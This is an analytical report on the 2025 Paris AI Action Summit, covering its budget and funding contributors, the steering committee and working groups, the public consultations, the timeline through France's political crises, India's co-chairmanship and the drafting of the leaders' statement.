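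The summit cost €11.45 million, according to the French government's accounts for 2025. A meeting between ministries had approved a budget of €11.1 million, and a European grant of €2 million brought the total available to €13.1 million. The accounts report a saving of "nearly €2 million" and credit it to careful management. The difference is €1.65 million, and it exists only because of the grant, since the summit cost €350,000 more than the ministries had approved.

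Four months later, the same department paid for the UN Ocean Conference in Nice, which cost €35.8 million, about three times as much as the AI summit, but lasted five days. The AI summit cost roughly €5.7 million per day and the ocean conference roughly €7.2 million. Neither looks extravagant beside the other, although the ocean conference stayed much further below its approved budget of €52.3 million.

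Yet the French state spent more than €11.45 million on the AI summit. The accounts class that sum as operating expenditure, which excludes state employees' pay, so it leaves out the salaries of officials whom ministries lent to the secretariat. The protocol department has separate budget lines for interpreters, airport receptions and visits by foreign leaders, including the official visit that Modi combined with the summit. Another budget line paid for foreign journalists and influencers to come to France and cover its summits, including this one. That programme brought 68 guests in 2025 and cost €370,000 in all. Police officers and soldiers presumably stayed on their own ministries' payrolls.

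The cost of the preparations in 2024 is also uncertain. Bouverot started in the spring and the secretariat was at work by July, but the 2025 accounts give no separate figure for those months. They put the combined cost of the AI summit and the ocean conference at €47.25 million, while the protocol department's payments for all international conferences in 2025 came to €46.69 million. Some of the spending on the two events must therefore have come from another budget line or another year.

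The official figure for putting on the event is €11.45 million, but apparently no published total includes salaries, security and all the work done in 2024. The full cost was certainly higher, by an amount that depends mostly on the size of the team, which is also unpublished.

### Who paid

The presidency ran the summit, but its budget does not appear among those that paid for it. The French government's accounts list these contributions:

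| Contributor | Amount (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Economy ministry | 2.68 |
| Foreign ministry | 2.00 |
| European Union | 2.00 |
| Defence ministry | 1.39 |
| Culture ministry | 0.89 |
| Ecology ministry | 0.45 |
| Interior ministry | 0.45 |
| Education ministry | 0.45 |
| Research ministry | 0.45 |
| Social affairs ministries | 0.45 |

The French amounts look as if officials agreed them in a meeting rather than basing them on what each ministry got from the summit. Five contributors paid the same sum, the culture ministry paid about twice as much and the economy ministry six times as much. The economy ministry's large share makes sense, given how much of the programme concerned business. Defence paid three times as much as research, which is harder to explain.

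The listed contributions add up to €11.21 million, €240,000 less than the summit cost. The foreign ministry probably covered the rest. The approved budget implied that the other ministries would provide €9.1 million, but they transferred only €7.21 million. The difference is close to the amount of the European grant, so the grant most likely reduced what they had to pay.

The European money probably came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, which helped organise the summit according to the AI Action Summit press kit. In 2025, only about €269,000 arrived in the account France used for the grant. The rest may have arrived in 2024, or France may still have been waiting for it at the end of 2025.

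The foreign ministry also had to wait for other ministries' money. Parliament had brought down Michel Barnier's government in December 2024, so France had no budget law for 2025 when the summit opened. Macron promulgated one on 14 February, three days after the summit closed. Until then, ministries worked under temporary rules that restricted new spending. The government then transferred money from other ministries to the foreign ministry's main budget twice that year, by decrees dated 9 July and 3 December. Either the foreign ministry covered the other ministries' share for at least five months, or some suppliers waited a long time to be paid.

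Splitting the cost across nine budgets also made it hard to follow. The budget law included only the foreign ministry's €2 million, less than a fifth of the total. To find the full cost, a deputy had to know that eight other budgets were contributing or wait for the accounts, which the government published in 2026.

The accounts list no companies as sponsors. The €13.1 million available in the budget that paid for the Grand Palais came entirely from French public money and the European grant. Companies could still have given money to the main event outside this budget, lent equipment or staff, or paid for events around the summit. Outside organisations held the receptions on the evening of 10 February, for example, and the Business Day took place on a privately owned campus.

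### The money announced at the summit

None of the much larger sums in the news that week paid for the summit. Current AI, a foundation, started with $400 million from the French government, philanthropists and companies, Computer Weekly reported. Its core partners included Google and Salesforce, which were therefore backing the foundation rather than the summit. The Convergence challenges offered more than €1 million in prizes, according to the French government, but they were part of France 2030. The Paris Peace Forum received €1 million through the foreign ministry's budget in 2025 as support for the Forum itself, not as a fee for its work on the summit.

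The largest figure was the €109 billion investment plan for AI that Macron announced on France 2 television the evening before the summit. *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, in the newsletter cafetech, treated the plan as a sign that the event had become a vast promotion of France. Most of the money was to come from private and foreign investors, largely for data centres. The plan was worth more than nine thousand times the recorded cost of the summit, so the meeting would have been cheap if it had attracted even a small part of that investment. But investors negotiate projects of this size over many months, and some may simply have held their announcements until the week of the summit, when the president wanted them.

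## What did the steering committee and the working groups do?

Before the summit, France asked many outsiders what the event should produce. Governments and international institutions sat on a steering committee, and five working groups, one for each theme, proposed projects. Thousands of people took part in an online consultation, and organisations around the world held their own conferences under the summit's name. All of them could make suggestions, but few people outside Macron's team, if any, seem to have been able to decide what to do with those suggestions.

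### The steering committee

The committee met five times and gave "high-level guidelines" to the working groups, according to the AI Action Summit press kit. If it started soon after Bouverot's appointment, it met about once every two months. France does not appear to have published the committee's meeting dates, minutes or list of members, although it put the membership of the working groups online.

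However, a few members are known. India had a seat. Australia did too, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. The European Commission and EU member states took part, though it is unclear whether all 27 states had their own seats. Universities, companies and civil society organisations also sent representatives. France presumably chose whom to invite, since no treaty or earlier summit entitled anyone to a place.

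Even the size of the committee is uncertain. The foreign ministry's web page on the summit, first published on 22 January 2025, lists "some 30" countries and international institutions. The press kit gives the number as "some 40", as does the copy on IEU Monitoring (2025), a website on EU affairs, which is dated 7 February. Ten members could have joined between those dates, but little of the committee's work would have remained by then, so it seems more likely that two offices were working from different lists.

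Descriptions of the committee's role differ more seriously. According to the press kit, it guides the working groups. The Australian department went further and credited the committee and the groups with leading the summit's outcomes. But in a note to EU ministers dated 26 November 2024, France wrote only that the special envoy "regularly updates" the committee, which makes it sound as if the committee was just kept informed. The note is probably the most reliable source, because it went to governments that had taken part and could have objected to a false description. A press kit is meant to impress, and the Australian department had reason to make its own seat sound important.

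The limited meeting time also suggests that the committee had a modest role. If each meeting lasted three hours, the 40 members would have had about 22 minutes each to speak over the whole preparation, even if Bouverot and her colleagues had said nothing. In that time, a member could object to a plan or ask for a missing subject to be added, but could not draft a plan. There is no public record of the committee voting on anything.

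The steering committee could not commit its members to the leaders' statement. Each government decided for itself whether to sign, and the United States and Britain refused, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

### The five working groups

The groups did the more detailed work, from June 2024 onwards. The press kit describes their membership in five different ways:

| Working group | Who took part | Main work |
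|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | More than 200 people | A global platform for shared data, open models and tools |
| Future of work | Almost 40 representatives of governments, employers, unions, companies and research | A network of observatories to measure AI's effects on work |
| Innovation and culture | More than 150 organisations in 20 countries gave their views on sustainable AI | Spreading AI, copyright, paying creators, environmental impact |
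| Trust in AI | More than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies, with the European Commission and international organisations | Cybersecurity, manipulated information, a review of existing safety commitments |
| Global governance | 70 partners | A survey of who governs AI and where the gaps are |

France does not seem to have published membership criteria, so it is hard to tell whether an organisation joined because it asked, because a theme lead knew it or because a government proposed it. The number of meetings is known for only one group, public interest AI, which had met three times by February. More than 200 people can't write a plan together in three meetings, so the group's lead, Martin Tisné, and a smaller circle must have done most of the work between meetings.

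Each group suggested "deliverables" of three kinds, called science, solutions and standards. Science meant studies, for instance of how AI affects children's development. Solutions were things people could use, such as open-source tools against cyberattacks. Standards included ways of identifying AI-generated content and common measures of AI's environmental impact. Macron had chosen these categories before the groups began to meet. He had named them by 22 May 2024, according to Bello's *Recommandations de FLI pour le Sommet pour l'Action sur l'IA* (2025), a submission from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology.

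In July, Bouverot set another limit when she told the Washington AI Network that the summit should take stock of companies' voluntary safety commitments but not add new ones. The trust group had barely started work by then, though it might well have reached the same view, since some companies had not yet carried out what they promised in Seoul.

By late November, the five themes had been narrowed to three priorities. In the note to EU ministers, France said the summit's main deliverables "could be" a global platform to help countries build AI skills and capacity, more environmentally sustainable AI, and clearer, more inclusive global governance. Work and trust stayed on the programme, but neither had a priority of its own. *France's AI summit to focus on capacity-building, sustainability, governance* (Bertuzzi, 2024) describes the note as a refinement of an earlier version. The public record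 does not show who chose the priorities or whether the steering committee discussed them first. This gap matters more than the missing list of members, because the choice was probably the most important of the whole preparation.

The groups lower down had more freedom because most of their projects needed only willing partners, so a few countries could start one without asking the other ninety. Australia joined the observatories on work, took part in the trust theme's follow-up to Bletchley and Seoul, and signed a separate statement on online harassment of women. It could have skipped any of these and still signed the leaders' statement. Proposals that supporters could carry out themselves therefore had a much better chance than those that required governments to accept a rule.

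### India's part in the preparations

India was a member of the steering committee and all five working groups, and it co-chaired the group on global governance. The organisers announced only in January 2025 that India would also co-chair the summit. No other foreign government is known to have had as many roles in organising it.

India could help France most in the governance group. According to the press kit, seven countries took part in all the main international initiatives on AI, while 119 took part in none. France was one of the seven. As a large developing country outside the G7, India could speak for countries outside these initiatives more convincingly than a rich country that took part in all of them. It also had its own interest in a summit about access to AI, skills and development.

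It is unclear how India used these positions. The press kit describes India as "fully involved" but attributes no proposal to it, and the governance group's papers do not seem to be public. The clearest example of joint work is a 90-minute official side event on AI policy on 10 February. Indian government offices and the Indian Institute of Science held it with Sciences Po, a Paris university, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India's *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*.

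### Asking the public and the experts

The public consultation on how to make AI serve the public good ran from 18 September to 4 November 2024 on Make.org, a French platform where people post short proposals and vote on each other's. Make.org's *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024) reports 11,661 participants, 649 proposals and 121,325 votes, or about ten votes per person.

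Participants mostly wanted more control over AI. The most popular idea, with 86% agreement, was to monitor its expansion and better define its role in society. Common ethics and global governance followed with 85%, then using AI to protect democracy with 84% and stronger laws with 81%. Participants were more divided on blunter proposals, such as stopping the use of AI altogether, which 49% agreed with and 39% disagreed with. They were much less keen on using AI in public decisions, and 55% rejected using it to help judges sentence repeat offenders.

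Anyone could take part, so these percentages describe only the people who did. Those aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but made up 42% of the population that Make.org used for comparison. People aged 25 to 44 made up 29% of that population and cast only 18% of the votes, although AI will affect much more of their working lives.

The comparison also raises doubts about how international the exercise was. In Make.org's reference population, 26% of people over 15 are at least 65, which fits France but is roughly double the worldwide share. Most of the first names beside the published proposals are French, and a couple of the proposals appear in French on the English page. The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* describes the exercise as drawing on citizens and experts "worldwide", which seems fair for the experts but overstated for the citizens.

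The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that works on AI governance, ran the expert part of the consultation. It consulted more than 200 people from universities, charities, unions and scientific bodies on five continents. They wanted scientific cooperation on AI risks, a public report card on whether companies keep their commitments, clear thresholds for oversight, a global education programme and a ranking of models by environmental performance. OpenMined contributed advice on auditing. Its paper *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit* refers to 200 expert organisations, whereas The Future Society reports 200 experts.

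The online consultation closed three weeks before France sent its three priorities to EU ministers, so the results could have influenced those priorities. The two overlap somewhat, since participants asked for global governance and experts for greener AI, but France had started work on both subjects well before. The organisers were still presenting the results in public on 7 February, when it was too late for the audience to change much. CESE's *IA : la voie citoyenne* (2025) describes that morning's event. (CESE is an official French assembly in which unions, employers and associations advise the government.)

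Separately, the organisers held five meetings for civil society, which more than 500 organisations attended. The press kit does not include the dates or what the participants asked for.

### Project calls and affiliated events

The call for public-interest projects had the clearest procedure. It drew 770 submissions from 111 countries, and an international selection committee chose 50 of them, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *The Forum's Guide to the AI Action Summit*. The winners included a Nigerian AI reading aid for blind people, a Mexican service for victims of online violence and an Argentine tool for anonymising court records. Large organisations were also eligible, and Microsoft and UNESCO were among those selected.

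This committee decided which projects got space at the Grand Palais, but its choice had no bearing on what leaders signed. Eighteen of the projects dealt with sustainable development, fourteen with governance, ethics and crisis response, and thirteen with trust, information and security, but only three with work and two with culture. Perhaps few people applied in those last two fields, or perhaps questions of pay and copyright are hard to present at an exhibition stand.

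About 100 affiliated events took place around the world under the name "Road to the Summit", most of them not organised by France. Bouverot said in her July interview that partnering with an event was a way "to say that this is an event that we like", and she hoped each one would create more interest in the Paris summit. When her interviewer mentioned that the Kennedy Center in Washington was planning an AI summit in September, Bouverot immediately offered to partner with it. A conference that Australia's National AI Centre held in October received the same recognition.

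The label required little of either side. Organisers got a connection to a summit of world leaders, and France could point to activity on several continents without paying for it. Some events may have produced useful ideas, but no published procedure required organisers to send their conclusions to Bouverot or required a working group to consider them. The press kit gives attendance as "hundreds of participants", or fewer than ten people per event. That is surely too low, which suggests that nobody counted carefully.

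### How the foundation took shape

The foundation for public interest AI is the easiest proposal to trace. It began as a demand for access to AI, which Bouverot said she heard "loud and clear" wherever she travelled. In July 2024, she called public interest AI the main deliverable she hoped to agree on, but did not mention a foundation. She wanted people in Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia and parts of Europe to be able to take part in AI, and proposed help with computing power, data and practical training.

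The working group had started in June, so it was already discussing the subject. By 26 November, the idea had become a "global platform" for capacity building, "partnered with other solutions on computing capacity or expertise". Computing power had been the first item on Bouverot's list in July, but this wording suggests that partners might now supply it. That would make sense, because a new body could spend its entire budget on chips without closing the gap with the big companies.

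When Bouverot presented the platform to the Assemblée nationale on 5 February, it had become a foundation and she no longer mentioned computing power. The press kit's description didn't mention computing power either, though neither description was a full list of activities. Governments were to provide half the funding, and industry and philanthropists a quarter each. This would have kept companies in the minority, which mattered because the project was meant to reduce dependence on them.

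The Élysée announced on 11 February that governments, philanthropies and technology companies had launched a partnership for public interest AI. *Brief of Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, from SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre, includes this in its list of announcements. The partnership, Current AI, started with somewhat less money than Bouverot had wanted for its first year.

Consultation probably influenced the foundation's purpose. Bouverot's account of the demand is believable, because many governments had good reason to want such help and a refusal would have been easy to notice in the meetings. The decision to create a foundation is harder to trace to outsiders. The Future Society's summary of the expert consultation lists uses of AI with broad support, such as healthcare and climate work, but no new funding body, and there was none among the leading ideas on Make.org either. Tisné,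 the foundation's founder, came from philanthropy, where creating a foundation is a natural answer to a problem. Only the working group's papers could show whether its members improved his plan a great deal or mostly listened to it.

### What the participation figures show

Official sources disagree on how many participants the working groups had. In her introduction to the press kit, Bouverot counts more than 700 "stakeholders" in the groups and says the organisers consulted another 800 companies and civil society organisations. The foreign ministry counts more than 800 participants in the groups alone. Its description of them, "public and private sector partners, researchers, NGOs from around the world", matches the press kit's almost word for word, so both probably come from the same text. Someone may have confused the two numbers, or the ministry may have added late arrivals when it updated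 its page in March 2026.

The figures for the five groups add up to about 560, but they mix individuals with governments and whole organisations. An organisation that sent three people could count once or three times, and one that joined two groups could count twice. The 800 consulted may also include many of the 700, so adding the two figures doesn't show that 1,500 different bodies helped prepare the summit.

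Whatever the exact numbers, France opened the preparations to far more people than a normal round of diplomacy would involve. Even if few suggestions succeed, this has some value because organisers hear objections early and participants meet others with whom they can start projects. The leaders' statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in English, also reflects this approach, endorsing an "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach" to AI.

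But the totals don't measure influence. Assessing influence requires comparing what people asked for with what they got, and considering whether the hosts would have done it anyway. FLI's submission allows this comparison because it is public and specific. FLI sent interim recommendations in November 2024 and a final version, addressed to Macron and Bouverot, on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened.

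One of Bello's recommendations, an independent AI foundation with a fund for small models built on good data for specific public-interest uses, closely matched the outcome. But Bouverot had told parliament about the foundation the day before Bello's recommendation, and the working group had been working on it since June. The interim version may have encouraged the organisers, but they had already been promoting a public-interest project for months, so it can't have given them the idea.

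FLI's more distinctive requests are a better test. It wanted governments to draw red lines around AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human control, seek power, deceive people, or help with weapons and cyberattacks. The leaders' statement contained no such red lines. FLI also proposed a live demonstration of dangerous abilities and a joint test of an advanced model by two countries' safety institutes. It suggested Singapore as a future host, but the next summit went to India.

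The submission may have been read even though the red lines were not adopted. Red lines would have required agreement among governments that could not agree even on a short, general statement, whereas a foundation needed only donors. FLI also cited the expert consultation when it asked France to persuade large companies to accept independent testing, which was a sensible way to show that others shared its demand. France had no duty to respond. Regulators often publish a list of proposals after a consultation, with reasons for accepting or rejecting them, but France did not. Participants could have learned more about their influence from such a list than from any headcount.

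Some of the organisations involved were themselves concerned about civil society's limited role. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, held three day-long seminars with more than 40 experts during 2024 and published a report just before the summit on what keeps civil society out of AI governance. Digital Journal reported that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found the Paris summit more inclusive than earlier ones but argued afterwards that attending was not enough and that non-profits and community leaders needed a real say in decisions.

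## What happened between the appointment and February 2025?

Bouverot had eleven months to prepare the summit. France had only a caretaker government for about twelve weeks, and a new US president took office three weeks before the opening.

| Date | The summit | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Macron appoints Bouverot | Gabriel Attal is prime minister |
| 21 May | Macron receives the AI sector at the Élysée | The Seoul summit opens |
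| June and July | The working groups start; Bouverot visits Germany, the UN and Washington | Macron dissolves the Assemblée nationale (9 June); Attal's government resigns (16 July) |
| September | The call for projects (3 September) and the public consultation (18 September) open | Michel Barnier becomes prime minister (5 September); Clara Chappaz becomes secretary of state for AI (21 September) |
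| November | France sends its programme to EU ministers (26 November) | Donald Trump wins the US election (5 November) |
| December | The Élysée says it has invited 90 countries (12 December) | Barnier's government falls (4 December); François Bayrou's takes office (23 December) |
| January 2025 | France announces India as co-chair (15 January) | Trump takes office (20 January) |
| 30 January to 7 February | Drafts of the leaders' statement circulate | |
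| 10 and 11 February | The summit takes place | The United States and Britain refuse to sign |

### Spring 2024

On 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, Macron received members of the AI sector at the Élysée. The meeting coincided with the Vivatech fair, and many of Macron's announcements there were domestic. According to the French government's *L'IA comme un accelerateur et un differentiateur d'innovation* (2024), he called AI a strategic priority, committed nearly €2.5 billion from France 2030 to it and named the nine winning AI Clusters.

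Bouverot spoke at the meeting. Axios' *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024) includes a photograph of her there. The caption gives her title as co-president of the AI committee, although she had been the summit envoy for two months. The photo agency may have used an old title. The caption also describes the meeting as part of "a summit on artificial intelligence", so the meeting is easy to confuse with the Paris summit she was preparing.

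Meanwhile, Henri Verdier, the digital ambassador, was describing the Paris summit to people who had followed the one in Seoul. *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, from Britain's Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), reports that France already had five tracks and wanted outsiders to join them, but Verdier did not explain how they could. By 22 May, Macron had also named the three kinds of result he wanted. Much of the summit's structure therefore existed before the working groups first met, and before anyone knew that France was about to hold an election.

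### The election and the July plan

On 9 June the far right won the European elections in France by a wide margin, and Macron dissolved the Assemblée nationale the same evening. No one won a majority in the snap election, which ended on 7 July.

Bouverot kept travelling. On 19 July she told the Washington AI Network that she had been in Germany the previous week, the week after the second round of voting. She had been at the United Nations on 18 July, the day the new Assemblée first sat and the economy ministry signed the order lending the summit its budget adviser. The government had resigned on 16 July. Her foreign hosts could not have known who would govern France by the autumn, but they knew that Macron's term ran until 2027.

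In the interview, Bouverot said that heads of state would meet on 11 February, after an "ecosystem day" on 10 February for start-ups, large companies, investors, academics, civil society and artists. Paris would host a broad set of events on AI and creation the weekend before. The weekend was still largely unplanned, since she asked the podcast's host for ideas.

Bouverot said that governments she met were keen to bring their start-ups, and asked whether France would organise something for them like Choose France, the yearly gathering at Versailles where the president courts foreign investors. The July plan had no separate business event, and the Business Day at Station F may have been partly a response to these requests.

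In Washington she met with Joe Biden's administration, but she cautioned that nobody knew how the November election would turn out. Biden withdrew from the race two days after she said this.

### A summer without a minister

Between the dissolution in June and Barnier's appointment in September, French technology companies were in "a state of limbo" over who would be the next digital minister, according to Davies's *France appoints first AI minister amid political unrest*. Preparations for the summit continued. On 3 September, two days before Macron chose Barnier, the Paris Peace Forum opened its call for public-interest projects. The Forum's *The Forum Launches a Call for Projects on AI* (2024) gives the same February dates as the July plan. The public consultation began on 18 September, when Barnier was prime minister but had not yet formed a government.

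Both projects relied heavily on organisations outside the state. The Paris Peace Forum and Make.org did not need a minister's approval to read applications or run a website, so their progress is weaker evidence of the envoy's influence than it first appears. But someone had to give them the summit's name and dates and promise them space at the Grand Palais, and in August 2024 a caretaker minister would have been poorly placed to make that promise.

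### Clara Chappaz and the division of labour

Clara Chappaz joined Barnier's government on 21 September 2024 as France's first secretary of state for AI. She was 35 and had spent three years running La French Tech, the state's programme for start-ups. Before that she had been chief business officer of Vestiaire Collective, a website for second-hand luxury clothes.

Her rank was low. The Journal officiel de la République française (2024) lists her last in the decree forming the government, under the minister for higher education and research. Her predecessor had worked under the economy minister. In a written question on 8 October, Philippe Latombe, a centrist deputy who follows digital policy, complained about both her rank and the change of ministry, and asked what the job covered and what resources she would have.

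The government took five months to reply. Its answer appeared on 11 March 2025, after the summit was over and Chappaz had moved to the economy ministry. The answer, in the Assemblée nationale's *Périmètre du portefeuille du secrétariat d'État chargé de l'IA et du numérique*, covers French AI policy, the application of European digital laws, cybersecurity, online harassment and help for people who struggle with technology, but it doesn't mention the summit.

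Chappaz did a good deal of summit work, although as minister she was formally responsible for policy and legislation, and the envoy for the summit. In November she went to San Francisco, where government institutes that test AI models were holding the first meeting of their international network. According to Axios' *France stakes its place as an AI hub* (2024), she met technology companies there and told journalists about the plans for Paris. A week later she and Bouverot launched the Convergence challenges together, and the government's press release names Chappaz first. In January she announced India's role after a cabinet meeting.

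The two women appear to have divided the public work partly by audience. Chappaz could speak for the government after a cabinet meeting, which Bouverot could not attend as a member. Bouverot had the working groups, the steering committee and six months of conversations that Chappaz had missed. The foreign affairs committee heard Bouverot before the summit and Chappaz after it, on 18 March 2025. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025), Chappaz calls the summit an immense success but does not claim to have organised it. She says that on her trips abroad beforehand, researchers, entrepreneurs and members of other governments told her they wanted to join France's approach.

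Neither woman seems to have said publicly how often they met or who gave way when they disagreed.

### December: the government falls

France set out its plan for the summit in a note to EU ministers dated 26 November, with a programme for each day from 6 to 11 February. On 2 December, Hamrakura's *France to Host AI Summit in February 2025* (2024) reported an Élysée statement with the same outline.

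Two days later, the Assemblée nationale voted out Barnier's government. France was due to present the summit to EU telecommunications ministers in Brussels on 6 December, so its representative there would be speaking for a government that had just fallen.

The day after the vote, Bouverot was at the Élysée for a conference called "No AI Without Women", one of the events leading up to the summit. Around that time she recorded a second interview with the Washington AI Network at Station F. In the extracts in White House Correspondents Insider's *Anne Bouverot Interview "Global Ecosystem of AI Coming Together"* (2024), she talked about jobs, schools, energy and competition between countries. She thought rivals could still agree on things useful to everybody. The extracts contain nothing about the French crisis.

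On 12 December, the day before Macron appointed Bayrou prime minister, the Élysée briefed the press on the summit. The Élysée had invited 90 countries, according to Lokmat Times' *India very important country; invited for AI Action Summit* (2024). Bayrou's government took office on 23 December. The Journal officiel de la République française shows that Chappaz remained responsible for AI and digital affairs in the new government, at a higher rank.

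### Did the envoy provide continuity?

The best evidence that she did is that the five themes from May and the dates from July stayed the same under three prime ministers. If the economy ministry had run the summit, the minister in charge would have changed twice during the preparations, from Bruno Le Maire to Antoine Armand to Éric Lombard. Each new minister would have had to learn the brief and might have wanted to change the plans. The foreign ministry would have been steadier, since its minister changed only once, in September.

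The strongest single example is the week of 12 December, when France had no government able to take on new business but the presidency could still say whom it had invited and what they would do in Paris. A minister in Barnier's defeated cabinet could have announced the same programme, but nobody would have known whether that minister would still be in office for the summit.

The envoy should not get too much credit. Civil servants keep working under caretaker governments, and once dozens of leaders have a date in their diaries, changing it is awkward for any host. Chappaz also kept her post in December, so the summit had the same minister from September onwards. Macron and his advisers would still have been there if he had chosen someone other than Bouverot or given the work to his own diplomatic staff. The president's fixed term was the summit's main protection, and appointing an envoy was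 one way to take advantage of it.

Bouverot's position also did not bring in the other ministries' money before the summit opened. No minister or official seems to have publicly described a decision that the crises delayed or that she rescued. The case for continuity therefore rests on what stayed the same, some of which would probably have done so anyway.

### Contacts with other governments

Much of the autumn's diplomacy took place in Paris. The Paris Peace Forum held its annual conference there on 11 and 12 November, and its website lists Bouverot as a moderator. The conference brings together officials, companies and campaigners, including many of the people she wanted at the summit. The listing suggests she had an opportunity to negotiate with them, but it doesn't show whom she met.

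The mid-December meeting with a South Korean official is better documented. Yoon had declared martial law the night before Barnier's government fell, so both countries were in political crisis. The official could not tell Bouverot who would come to Paris, though she knew who would receive them.

Chappaz told deputies in March that Britain had taken a large part in the preparatory work. The British government had therefore been in the discussions for months when it refused to sign the statement.

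The United States was harder to prepare for. In San Francisco on 21 November, Chappaz said that everyone would be invited and that she couldn't predict how things would develop. Macron said the same month that he had invited Trump and Elon Musk. On 6 January he told France's ambassadors that Trump had "a solid ally in France" (Newsday, 2025). In the same speech he presented the summit as a chance to talk with the United States, China, India and the Gulf states, according to Free Press Journal's *France To Host AI Summit On Feb 11-12*. He gave the summit's dates as a day later than they were, and the newspaper repeated the error in its headline but corrected it in the text.

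Until 20 January, nobody in Washington could both negotiate and expect to be in office for the summit, because the officials Bouverot had met in July were leaving and Trump's were not yet in place. One of Trump's first acts as president was to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. The French then had three weeks to reach an understanding with an administration that was still working out its own policy. Holding the summit in autumn 2024, as first planned, would have avoided this problem, although any promises from Biden's officials might not have lasted long.

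### India becomes co-chair

India was named co-chair late in the preparations. The note of 26 November does not mention a co-chair. At the briefing on 12 December, the Élysée called India "a very important country" and said the two governments were working closely together, but still described India as one of the 90 invited countries. On 6 January, Macron told the ambassadors that Narendra Modi would attend.

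On 15 January, Chappaz announced after a cabinet meeting that France would co-chair the summit with India, as Agence France-Presse reported in a story published by Firstpost as *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025). Modi had already confirmed that he would attend. India's foreign ministry still used more modest language on 31 January, when its spokesperson said that Macron had invited Modi to the summit and that India had accepted, as quoted in Northeast Live's *PM Modi ‘accepted’ French President’s invite to attend AI Summit, MEA says* (2025).

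The two governments probably settled the matter between mid-December and mid-January, though they may have agreed earlier and waited until France had a government and Modi had a firm travel plan. The Élysée had already worked with India on the preparations.

India received the co-chair title less than four weeks before the summit, when the themes were eight months old and the programme was largely fixed. Any influence it had over the content must therefore have come mostly through its earlier work in the groups. As co-chair, it could still help with the wording of the leaders' statement and persuade hesitant governments to sign. Modi's presence also gave Macron another leader to share the platform with while the American position was uncertain.

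### The leaders' statement

The last weeks of negotiation are known only from leaked drafts. In the week before the summit, *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, published a draft dated 30 January. It already had its title, "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". Transformer thought American officials were unlikely to sign it.

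Other drafts show the text getting weaker. On 4 February, Hersey (2025) reported in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* that the drafters had made further cuts to what the statement would promise on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance. They had also given the United Nations more prominence and the OECD less. This is understandable if the aim was to attract many signatures, since far more countries belong to the UN than to the OECD, but the resulting text would commit every signatory to less.

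Hersey also found Kigali, the capital of Rwanda, named as the possible host of a next summit. This may have been a misunderstanding. The later text lists "the Kigali Summit" among coming events, alongside a UNESCO forum and a conference in China, and Kigali hosted a separate summit on AI in Africa that April.

The negotiators had more or less finished by 7 February. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is the version sent to EU governments that day as the text "to be adopted" in Paris. It has "XX" in place of the number of countries, but it already describes the summit's discussions in the past tense, three days before they began. One passage says participants discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time". Such statements are normally written in advance because leaders rarely have time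 to negotiate wording, so little of the text depended on what was said at the Grand Palais.

The English is rough in places. One priority runs together innovation, market concentration and "industrial recovery" without a comma, and its meaning is unclear. Many governments had probably added phrases, and either there was no time to tidy them or nobody wanted to risk reopening the wording.

The opening of the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), dated 11 February, closely follows the text of 7 February, with "more than 100 countries" filling the blank. According to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*, the Americans had reportedly objected to the words "sustainable and inclusive". Those words had been in the title since at least 30 January, so if the report is right, the hosts had time to remove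 them and preferred to keep them. China signed, according to Hallam's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

### From the July plan to the event

The summit largely followed Bouverot's July outline, with a cultural weekend, a wider forum on 10 February and the leaders' meeting on 11 February. She told the Assemblée nationale that she had found venues for the weekend, including the national library's François-Mitterrand site and the Conciergerie, a medieval palace and former prison.

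Most of the changes were additions. By late November, the organisers had added two science days at the start of the programme, on 6 and 7 February, extending it from a long weekend to a week. They had also added Macron's dinner at the Élysée on the 10th. The Embassy of India in Paris' *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) treats that dinner, which heads of AI companies also attended, as the start of the leaders' part of the summit. The 11th came to include Business Day at Station F and, according to the foreign ministry's web page, more than 100 events around the city, most of which anyone following the leaders' session that morning had to miss.

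The organisers gave different accounts of that session while planning it. In July, Bouverot called it a meeting of heads of state. The November note described a plenary for leaders and prominent figures from civil society. At the December briefing, the Élysée said it would be for heads of state only. The plan may have changed twice between July and December, or the people describing it may have been using different versions.

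Expected attendance shrank more than the programme did. In the December write-up of Bouverot's interview, the summit was to bring together more than 95 heads of state. The writer probably confused countries with leaders, since the Élysée had invited 90 countries. The French Foreign Ministry later counted 28 heads of state and government at the summit, alongside 468 company leaders. Most participating countries therefore sent a minister or an official, although Bouverot had described the summit in July as a meeting of heads of state.

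## Did control by the presidency shape the summit's priorities?

Critics accused France of taking over a series of meetings about the dangers of AI and using it to promote French industry. They were largely right that the priorities had changed. It is harder to show that the Élysée's control of the preparations caused the change, because Britain also ran its summit through representatives of its head of government, yet made safety the main subject.

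### The charge against the organisers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, said shortly before the summit that people worried about safety thought France had made it a lower priority. France seemed to him to want to push ahead and to be assuring companies that they would face no obligations if they came to do business. Andrea Miotti of Control AI, who had compared the event to an industry fair, accused the organisers of taking a summit about safety and "turning it away". He thought the new message was to stop talking about risks and start talking about innovation.

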